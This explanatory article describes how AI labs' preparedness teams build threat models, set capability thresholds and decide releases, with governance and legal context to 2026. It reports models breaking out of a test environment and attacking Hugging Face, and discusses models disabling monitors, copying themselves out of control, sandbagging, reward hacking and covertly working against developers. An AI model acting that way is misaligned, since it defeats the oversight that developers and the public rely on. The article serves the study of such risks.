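# Preparedness teams at AI labs: how risk analysts build threat models and set evaluations

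## What a preparedness team is

A preparedness team is a group inside an AI company that works out how the company's most capable models could contribute to a catastrophe, tests whether they can do so yet, and advises on what must be in place before the company trains them further or releases them. The name comes from OpenAI, which set up a team called Preparedness in 2023. At other companies, staff do this work under other names. The work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

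A preparedness team works under a safety framework, a published policy in which the company lists the severe risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what safeguards each level of risk requires. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, in which "severe harm" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of what goes wrong with AI products, from bad medical advice to a faked video of a politician, falls far below that threshold and is someone else's responsibility.

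OpenAI's job advertisement *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* divides the team's work into tracking, mitigation and coordination. The team monitors and predicts the capabilities and tendencies of frontier models. It makes sure safeguards will be ready in time for threats that may arise later. It also maintains the preparedness framework and works with other departments to meet the framework's targets. The threat modeler is the team's risk analyst, who has to explain why and when a given danger deserves an expensive safeguard.

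### Why companies have them

A preparedness team has to work out what could go wrong from what models can do, because no AI catastrophe of the size it worries about has happened yet. Most other safety teams can study past incidents. A bank's fraud department studies last month's fraud, and air-crash investigators examine wreckage.

Waiting for the first case would be a poor alternative. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry, the team's first head, pointed out that a company that discovers a dangerous ability late may find the harm already under way (Madry, 2023). The discovery also gives thieves a stronger reason to steal the model, so security has to be strong enough beforehand. In the first, "beta" version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) said it forecasts risks as well as measuring them because many of the safeguards for the upper risk levels take a while to build. If hardening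 a data centre takes six months, for example, the company needs a warning at least six months before the model becomes dangerous.

The obvious worry about this kind of reasoning is that anyone can invent disasters, and no incident record exists to correct them. Madry accepted part of this. He valued elaborate scenarios for widening the search, but he also wanted the team to be able to establish whether a risk was real. He thought it was even more important to be able to establish that a risk was not real yet. A team needs very good grounds for that conclusion. His *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), given to a US Senate forum that same month, described the aim as moving the discussion from hypothetical scenarios to measurement and data-driven prediction.

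OpenAI releases models in stages partly to learn from what people do with them, and Madry thought that some dangers would never occur to a few clever people sitting in a room. *Frontier risk and preparedness*, which announced OpenAI's team, also invited the public to enter a contest for overlooked kinds of catastrophic misuse. It drew hundreds of entries. The winning entries included schemes to set off a financial crisis in a strategically important country and to crash planes by interfering with radio frequencies. Roughly 70% of entrants stressed that models could make malicious people more persuasive, though OpenAI later dropped persuasion from its framework.

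### From threat model to release decision

An analyst starts with a threat model, which is a structured account of who or what could cause a severe harm, by which steps, and what AI changes about it. Suppose a criminal gang wants to black out a region's power grid with a cyberattack. It has to choose a target, find a flaw in well-protected software, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in), move through the network unnoticed and then do the damage. This sequence, from access to a model through to the harm, is the risk pathway. The step that most limits success today is the bottleneck, which in this case is plausibly writing the exploit. OpenAI reasoned in its beta framework that exploits against hardened targets are scarce, and that a model able to produce them would help attackers of many skill levels.

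Analysts use the bottleneck to help choose a capability threshold, a defined level of ability at which a model would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

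The team uses evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to find out whether a given model has got that far. It may fix an indicative threshold in advance, a score that it will treat as a sign that the model has crossed the line. A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to draw out the model's full ability with tools, prompting or further training, as a determined attacker would. This effort is called elicitation. If people are misusing the model, the analyst wants to know the uplift, which is how much better they do at the task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. If the model itself might act harmfully, the team also needs to know its propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted.

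After the company adds safeguards, the team estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the threat models and test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the decision.

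In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model was its first to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Two months later the company gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* relays OpenAI's claims that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity, and helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them new. OpenAI released the model to a small group of vetted customers, who are supposed to use it to repair software before attackers exploit the flaws.

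That decision makes sense only given a threat model. Vetting customers keeps the tool away from the gang, but it wouldn't stop a model that attacked systems on its own. A team worried about that would need different safeguards.

### How it differs from neighbouring teams

**Trust and safety** staff enforce a product's rules against everyday abuse such as fraud and harassment. They see many cases, which they can count, and each is small compared with the severe harms that preparedness teams study. OpenAI draws the line between the two fields so that persuasion, one of its preparedness team's original subjects, now falls outside preparedness. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves it to the company's rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The two fields still share some tools. OpenAI's job advertisement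 *Data Scientist, Preparedness* is for someone to improve the classifiers that block dangerous requests, so that they miss less harm and obstruct fewer legitimate users. Trust and safety staff do similar work, and the advertisement lists experience in that field as helpful but not required.

**Threat intelligence** deals with existing adversaries. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* places this team in the Security department, where its members trace attackers through internal logs and outside data and disrupt them. A threat modeler's adversary may be someone who would act only if a better model were available. Under the beta framework, the Preparedness team drew on reports of observed misuse when it rated models, so it used threat intelligence findings. But a lack of misuse today is weak evidence about the next model, because nobody could have misused an ability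 that no model had yet.

**Information security** protects the company's own systems, including the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone who copies them can use to run the model. Under the beta framework, a rating or forecast of "high" risk before safeguards required OpenAI to strengthen its security. The Security team assessed and built the controls, while Preparedness established why they were needed and by when.

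**Red teaming** is a method that preparedness teams use often, as do others. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) treats it as another name for adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer who gets past a safeguard shows that it can be bypassed. Judging how much that matters requires knowing what an attacker would gain and what obstacles would remain.

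**Alignment research**, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, is the hardest to separate from preparedness work. In his 2023 talk, Madry placed three OpenAI teams on a spectrum. Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's products, Preparedness with bad people doing bad things with AI, and Superalignment with bad AIs harming people. These categories overlap. The descriptions of Safety Systems and Preparedness are nearly the same, though Preparedness was distinct in its interest in how the danger would change over time. Preparedness also dealt with bad AIs. The framework OpenAI published that month tracked "model autonomy", which covered a model's ability to copy itself out of the company's control.

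The overlap with alignment research has since grown. OpenAI now asks its threat modeler to cover loss of control and self-improvement as well as biological and cyber misuse, and Preparedness has become part of Safety Systems. The tasks still differ, because an alignment researcher tries to make the model behave, while a preparedness analyst asks what would happen if it didn't and whether the means of preventing or containing the harm will be ready in time.

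### How OpenAI's team developed

In July 2023 OpenAI and other AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. That October OpenAI announced the Preparedness team, led by Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The announcement listed four areas: individualised persuasion; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and autonomous replication and adaptation (a model's ability to spread and sustain itself). The first two vacancies, according to the technology news site DIGIT, were for a research engineer and a national security threat researcher, so the team wanted people who could build tests as well as people who understood adversaries.

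The beta framework followed on 18 December 2023. It graded each area as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards, and allowed OpenAI to release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI called the levels and thresholds speculative and expected research to refine them.

In Version 2, of 15 April 2025, OpenAI reduced the four levels to two: High, for abilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that could open unprecedented ones. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. The tracked areas became biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put several other subjects, including nuclear and radiological threats and sandbagging (when a model deliberately underperforms), on a research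 list because they did not yet meet its new criteria for tracking.

The leadership of OpenAI's preparedness team has changed several times. OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast': Sam Altman hires ex-Anthropic engineer*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela later held the post before becoming head of recruiting, and Lilian Weng also held it for a time, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman wants to pay some lucky person $555,000 a year*. OpenAI advertised the position again in December 2025. It went to Dylan Scandinaro, who came from a safety team at rival Anthropic, and the hire was announced on 3 February 2026, according to *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026).

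By August, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI had denied it (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Counterparts at other companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy slightly earlier, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, it was the first published framework of this kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap and for Risk Reports with external review. Someone has to run this work, and the May 2025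 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed Anthropic to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team does much of the technical investigation. Anthropic says the team studies what frontier models mean for national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. An undated recruiting post by Heaton, a team member, *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, lists vacancies in those three fields and in evaluations for the Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the team directly to that policy. The team also warns of potential risks. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that models were approaching, and in some cases exceeding, undergraduate skill in cybersecurity and expert knowledge in some areas of biology, but had not reached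 the level at which the company would see a substantially higher risk to national security.

The team's emphasis has shifted since then. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* describes the team's focus for 2026 as self-improving, highly autonomous systems, especially those that can act on the physical world, and the defences against them. The same advertisement places the team in Anthropic's Policy organisation, whereas OpenAI's team is grouped with safety researchers. This placement probably affects the work, since Anthropic's engineers also have to turn their findings into demonstrations for policymakers and the public, which OpenAI's description of its threat modeler role doesn't mention.

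Google DeepMind and Meta are better known for their frameworks than for the staff behind them. Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its frontier safety staff test the company's Gemini models against the framework's "critical capability levels", which are similar to OpenAI's thresholds. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, covering cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta started with the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, then worked out what a model would have to contribute to them.

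## What the risk analyst does and who decides

Somebody has to write down the reasoning and persuade colleagues to spend money on it, whether a company starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent, as Meta did, or from what its models can do. At OpenAI this is the threat modeler's job. The threat modeler doesn't decide whether a model is released. An advisory group, the chief executive and, if it chooses to step in, the board all have more say in that decision.

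### The threat modeler's duties

In its advertisement for the post, OpenAI asks for threat models of misuse, including biology, cyber and "attack planning", and of harm from the model's own behaviour, such as loss of control. OpenAI wants the misuse threat models to be "comprehensive" and the loss-of-control ones to be "plausible and convincing", perhaps because most people already accept that terrorists exist, while an analyst who writes about a model evading its developers has to persuade readers who doubt that the threat is real.

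The analyst also forecasts risks, using technical judgement, simulated attacks and emerging trends. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), work on safeguards starts once a model looks likely to cross a capability threshold, even if nobody has formally found that it has. Someone therefore has to judge when a crossing is likely. If the forecast is too early, engineers spend months on a defence that no model needs yet. If it is too late, a finished model has to wait for safeguards or is released with makeshift ones.

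The risk analyst also works with the people who build the evaluations to make sure the tests cover the severe risks. OpenAI's biological evaluations, for instance, follow five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If the tests covered only ideation and acquisition, accurate scores could still make a dangerous model look harmless. The model might add little to what a good library offers at those stages but be excellent at the laboratory troubleshooting that comes later.

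The analyst then works with OpenAI's biology and cyber leads to estimate how much risk would remain with the planned safeguards in place. This depends on how persistent the person making the requests is, as well as on the filter's success rate. A filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests is good protection against someone who asks once out of curiosity. But someone who rephrases the request twenty times, with an independent 5% chance of success each time, has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). If OpenAI closes the account after three blocked attempts, that chance falls to about 14%, at least until the person opens another account. The leads therefore need the threat model to specify which of these people the safeguard has to stop.

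The analyst also has to defend the most resource-intensive safeguards to colleagues. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A research team that wants that computing power for training will reasonably ask what the company gets in return. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives as the reason the July 2026 incident in which the company's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. An explanation like this is useful to a sceptical colleague because it identifies both the pathway and the safeguard that failed.

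### Colleagues with neighbouring jobs

The threat modeler shares the work with other specialists. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* describes a job building evaluations and inventing safeguards, with techniques such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), and designing red-teaming of the whole safety system. OpenAI also wants a data scientist for the team to work on safeguards that are already running. This person has to improve the classifiers and work out whether, for example, a run of customer complaints means that attackers have changed their methods. The head of preparedness, according to OpenAI's advertisement for that post, leads a small team and is responsible for the whole programme of evaluations, threat models and mitigations.

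If the claim is that a beginner could use a model to rescue a failed laboratory procedure, the threat modeler works out whether failed procedures are what holds beginners back. The researcher tests whether the model helps beginners rescue them, and builds a safeguard to stop the model from giving that help. The data scientist counts how often the safeguard fails once the public is using the model. The head of preparedness must make sure the results affect the launch decision.

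The jobs overlap a good deal. OpenAI's researcher also looks for emerging risks, and its data scientist may extend monitoring to sabotage by the model itself. The threat modeler seems to differ from both in having an overview. OpenAI describes the role as a "central node" connecting technical, governance and policy staff.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team hires mostly by field, so an engineer there probably works on one danger from experiment to public demonstration, while OpenAI's threat modeler compares several dangers. Google DeepMind sets its critical capability levels by analysing the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, so its frontier safety staff also need threat models, whatever their job titles.

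### One model on its way to release

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is much better than its predecessor at troubleshooting laboratory work, and wants to put it in ChatGPT. The process described here comes from the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI has said it is rewriting, so details may change. OpenAI doesn't say who writes the reports involved, and the analyst's role in them is inferred from the duties in the job advertisement.

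By this point the analyst has written the threat model for biological weapons, and the Safety Advisory Group has reviewed and approved it. The review gives the group an early chance to overrule the analyst. If the group finds a pathway far-fetched, OpenAI will probably never set a threshold or build a test for it.

The team then has to establish whether the framework applies to the new model. OpenAI applies it to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report covers the risks. Every frontier model intended for outside release is in scope, and so is any significantly more capable agent that only employees will use. An old model can come back into scope if OpenAI publishes its weights or lets customers fine-tune it, since the earlier reports were based on the assumption that nobody could do either. The analyst forecasts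 what the model might be able to do and gives a view on whether an earlier Safeguards Report still covers the threat model. The SAG decides doubtful cases.

The laboratory model is plainly in scope. The team runs its automated tests and sends the SAG a Capabilities Report with the results and anything that should affect how the group reads them. The analyst can explain what the scores imply for the people in the threat model, such as a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known pathogen. The SAG may decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which could mean red-teaming by experts or a study in a real laboratory. Because it weighs all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, it can reject the team's interpretation of a score in either direction. Similarly, OpenAI first announced that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity,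 then gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations before making the designation on 1 September 2026.

If the laboratory model is at High, OpenAI needs a Safeguards Report, and here the threat model does most of its work. The report lists the ways in which severe harm could come about in this particular deployment and matches each to safeguards and security controls. It also gives evidence of how well they work, estimates the residual risk and sets out the limits of the information. For the laboratory model the list might include:

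- a user who tricks the model into dropping its refusals
- a banned user who comes back under another name
- a thief who copies the weights.

Each safeguard covers only some routes to misuse. Encrypting a model's weights does not stop a banned user who regains access, for example, and refusal training does not help if someone steals the weights. Leaving a route off the analyst's list is therefore worse than having a weak safeguard, because nobody will have tested a defence against it. The analyst is responsible for getting the list right and works with the biology lead to estimate the remaining risk.

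The SAG can respond by recommending deployment, by asking for more tests of the safeguards, or by finding them inadequate and proposing better ones or a different kind of release. It aims to make its demands as targeted and undisruptive as possible. It also considers how much danger other companies' models already pose. OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones, and if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The analyst would then have to argue in writing that OpenAI's model adds little danger because the rival's is already available.

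OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decision and can reject the SAG's advice. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, as well as its chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

The board is the only check above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course if necessary. But directors can use that power only if they learn that something is wrong. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, and they may report suspected violations of the framework.

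So the analyst has influence but no veto. One argument for this arrangement is that a committee that could block a release, but lost nothing by doing so, would have little reason ever to approve one. The weakness is that the SAG's members are appointed by the people whose launches they review. The written record therefore matters a great deal, and it needs to be specific, because a vague report shields everyone involved from blame without protecting the public. If the analyst has written that a particular pathway remains open and roughly how likely it is, an executive who goes ahead has knowingly accepted that risk, and the board can hold the executive accountable for it.

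OpenAI has since added checks at earlier points. In November 2026 it described three stages: a model is trained and tested in sandboxes, then used by employees, then released more widely. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company has also introduced safety cases, and it cites paused training and the delayed GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that it will wait when it needs to. The analyst probably now writes about models that may never reach a customer. OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, so it is less clear how often the group is involved.

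### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its framework that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's. The companies differ more in who receives the reports. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the capability report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the determination together. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. OpenAI's framework gives its board the right to review such decisions and evidence, but doesn't require the company to share them before deployment. Anthropic's current policy adds external review of its Risk Reports.

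Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils had to approve a response plan for any model that reached a warning threshold. A model that had reached a critical capability level also could not be generally released until a governance body found its safety case adequate. On paper, this is a stronger role than the SAG's, since the councils can refuse approval. But all of the councils are part of Google, and the framework did not specify which would act in a given case.

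### One central team or several domain leads

All of these arrangements assume that somebody can compare the different dangers. In August 2026, a public dispute arose at OpenAI over whether this requires a central team.

The best reason for a central team is that dangers combine. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a model with High cyber abilities that can also act for long periods without direction. Such a model might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. Suppose the biology lead has approved the laboratory model because monitors catch dangerous conversations, and the cyber lead then discovers that the model can switch monitors off. The biology lead's argument no longer holds, but the biology lead may never see the result, or may assume it is somebody else's problem. A team responsible for both threat models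 is more likely to notice the conflict. It can also consider whether the next engineer would do more good in biology or in cyber, and pick up risks that belong to neither.

However, a generalist can't judge whether a laboratory protocol would work or whether an exploit is new. Domain experts wrote OpenAI's biological evaluations for this reason. Leads who work alongside the people training the models will also hear about changes sooner, and may find it easier to get a safeguard built than an analyst from another department.

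The dispute followed a reorganisation at OpenAI. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that his replacement would be an executive in charge of both teams. Such an executive can make safety work part of training from the start, but also bears the consequences of every delay.

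On 17 August, Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved the team at the end of July. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams took over its subjects, with different people responsible for biology and cyber. Constantin added that nobody appeared to have lost a job, and concluded that no single team now had an overview of all these subjects.

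OpenAI told Constantin the next day that it had not disbanded the team. It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The company gave the same statement to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat, whose article *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) also listed recent departures, including the ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article.

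The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both describe senior people running separate domains, but they differ on whether those people, who share a boss, still amount to a team. OpenAI's statement responds well to worries about expertise, but less well to worries about whether anyone is assessing risks across all the domains. The three domains it lists are the framework's three tracked categories. The ability to act for long periods without direction, which makes the cyber risk much worse, is only on the framework's research list. Jain could assess risks across the domains herself, though a head of safety has many other duties. The statement also doesn't mention Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired to run preparedness only that February.

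A company can combine the two designs. OpenAI's advertisement for a threat modeler assumes that biology and cyber leads exist and asks for someone to connect them. It matters more that someone has the time and standing to do this job than that the company keeps a formal team.

The formal process was evidently still in place after the summer. OpenAI rated Astra under the framework in September, and in November it still gave the SAG and the board's safety committee a role in reviewing and overseeing its decisions. It is harder to tell from outside who now writes the threat models that go into the process.

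### What the law asks of these documents

Companies used to rely on threat models and test results to support voluntary promises, and now they also use them to meet legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The California law requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The EU code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

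The largest change for the analyst is that the governance framework sets a lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A cyberattack on hospitals that led to 60 deaths would count, although it falls far short of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework also covers more kinds of risk, including nuclear and radiological threats as well as biological and chemical ones. It includes harmful manipulation, even though OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and prefers to monitor for it after release.

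The rules also affect what the analyst has to put in writing. For each model covered, OpenAI writes a report that documents its assessments and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report must also give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This may be the most useful requirement, because it makes the company state in advance what would change its mind. For its most capable models, OpenAI considers every six months whether the report needs an update. In the EU, it also has to reassess a model if, for example, a serious incident undermines the original reasoning.

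OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in Europe, where its board oversees systemic risk. The head of preparedness and the SAG are among those who may propose changes to the governance framework, and OpenAI's lawyers run the process. OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for release decisions, so the chief executive still makes them.

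The documents may also end up in court. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit relies on public nuisance law and a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards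 it has produced since July.

These are allegations, but they bear on the analyst's work. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "entirely foreseeable", and a threat modeler's job is to foresee such incidents. A threat model that predicted an incident could become evidence that the company knew about the risk. That gives executives a reason to act on what analysts write, but it also gives lawyers a reason to want analysts to write less.

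### What embedded assessors can check

On the day California sued, OpenAI named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would study its systems from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for this work on matters such as conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that OpenAI signed in September, includes a commitment to independent assessments.

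The embedded organisations have narrow assignments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether selected models, some unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would catch them. METR will separately assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish findings. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce plans to spend six weeks on site assessing how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task as intended).

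Apollo will have four months, which is a clear improvement. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts this and criticises the new terms, under which OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, and selects the staff whom Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but much of the criticism rests on terms that the assessors and the company published themselves.

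Access to employees is the main complaint elsewhere too. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees properly. OpenAI responded that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four organisations are credible and that the scheme plausibly meets the White House commitment, but that it falls short of the "employee-level access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on 12 September.

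For preparedness work, the subjects the assessors are assigned matter as much as the access they get. They can test much of what OpenAI claims about misaligned models, including whether its monitors would notice one. But as ITPro describes their assignments, none of the four is checking how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether the SAG gave leadership sound advice. An assessor with the right documents could still judge whether the argument in a Safeguards Report is coherent. The assessor would probably need to talk to the analyst, though, to learn whether the analyst had objected and whether someone had removed the objection.

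## What counts as a threat model

The argument in a Safeguards Report is only as good as the threat model behind it. People use "threat model" loosely to mean a list of worries, a story about a terrorist, or a spreadsheet of probabilities. A preparedness analyst needs something more definite, because colleagues will use it to choose tests and decide which dangers to leave out.

### The parts of a threat model

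A complete threat model has six parts. The example is again the gang that wants to black out a power grid, with invented details.

| Part | What the analyst has to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what causes the harm, and why | A criminal gang that wants a ransom |
| Resources | Skill, money, time, helpers, equipment | Ten people, $200,000, six months |
| Risk pathway | The steps from access to the model to the harm | Choose a target, find a flaw, write an exploit, move through the network, cut the power |
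| Bottleneck | The step that most limits success today | Writing the exploit |
| Harm and its scale | What happens, and to how many people | A region without power for weeks |
| Baseline without AI | How far the actor would get anyway | The gang finds flaws but can't exploit them |

Changing one part can change the others. If the gang has $10 million, it may be able to buy an exploit from a broker, and the bottleneck moves to a later step, such as staying unnoticed in the network. A model that writes exploits would then help it much less. An analyst who is vague about resources can therefore reach almost any conclusion about how much the model helps.

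OpenAI summarizes its biological threat model in a few lines. The actor is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The harm is more frequent attacks by non-state groups using known biological or chemical agents, and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The summary doesn't specify the novice's money, time or helpers, or a number of deaths. The version that the SAG approves is presumably fuller, but outsiders have to guess at the missing details to check whether OpenAI's tests suit the threat.

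The actor can also be the model itself, whose resources are whatever permissions, computing power and accounts it can get. OpenAI plans safeguards separately for malicious users and misaligned models. Mowshowitz objected in his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this division leaves out plain mistakes and dangers that arise when several AI systems interact.

### What a threat model is not

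A hazard list only names dangers. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, lists cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Staff can use such a list to decide where to look, but nobody can design a test from the words "cyber offence" alone.

A scenario is a single story of how a harm happens, such as a particular gang attacking a particular power company. OpenAI mentions "risk scenarios and threat models" as separate products of its work. Writing out a scenario in order is a good way to notice a missing step. But each added detail makes that exact scenario less likely, and a safeguard that stops only one gang is of little use. A threat model should therefore cover all the scenarios that share a kind of actor and a bottleneck.

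A forecast gives a date or a probability. Someone could correctly predict that models will write exploits for hardened targets by next spring without considering who would use them. The analyst needs a threat model to know which ability to forecast.

A quantified risk model assigns numbers to the steps of an attack. An attacker who must complete four steps, with an independent 50% chance at each, succeeds about 6% of the time, and an AI model that makes one step certain doubles that chance. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for all the categories in its governance framework except manipulation. Such numbers are of little use if the analyst has missed the route attackers would take. A threat model can be useful before anyone has numbers, because it can show that a safeguard protects the wrong step.

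In software engineering, "threat modelling" starts with a system to defend, such as a bank's payment server. Engineers map its components, mark the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, and ask how an attacker could cross each one. They know what they are protecting because they built it or run it. A preparedness analyst starts instead with an AI capability and has to ask what anyone might use it against.

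Since the Hugging Face incident, the two jobs have overlapped more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes removing vulnerable shared services from the research environment, cutting standing privileges and improving trust boundaries. These measures are familiar to security engineers, but the attacker may now be the model that OpenAI is training.

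### Five criteria for tracking a danger

An analyst can write many more threat models than a company can test for at every release. OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired these criteria.

A risk is **plausible** if someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm. This rules out fears based only on the idea that a very intelligent machine might do something terrible. But the result depends on what the people applying the criterion can imagine. Mowshowitz thinks that defending only against moves you can lay out in detail is bound to fail once a system knows more than you do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made the search for "unknown unknowns" one of its five elements, but Version 2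 has no equivalent category. OpenAI can still add a danger once somebody has described it. In OpenAI's defence, nobody can build a specific safeguard against a danger nobody can describe, though general precautions such as good security and gradual release would help.

To be **measurable**, a risk needs tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". This matters because OpenAI promises to act when a model crosses a threshold, and the promise means little if nobody can tell whether the model has crossed it.

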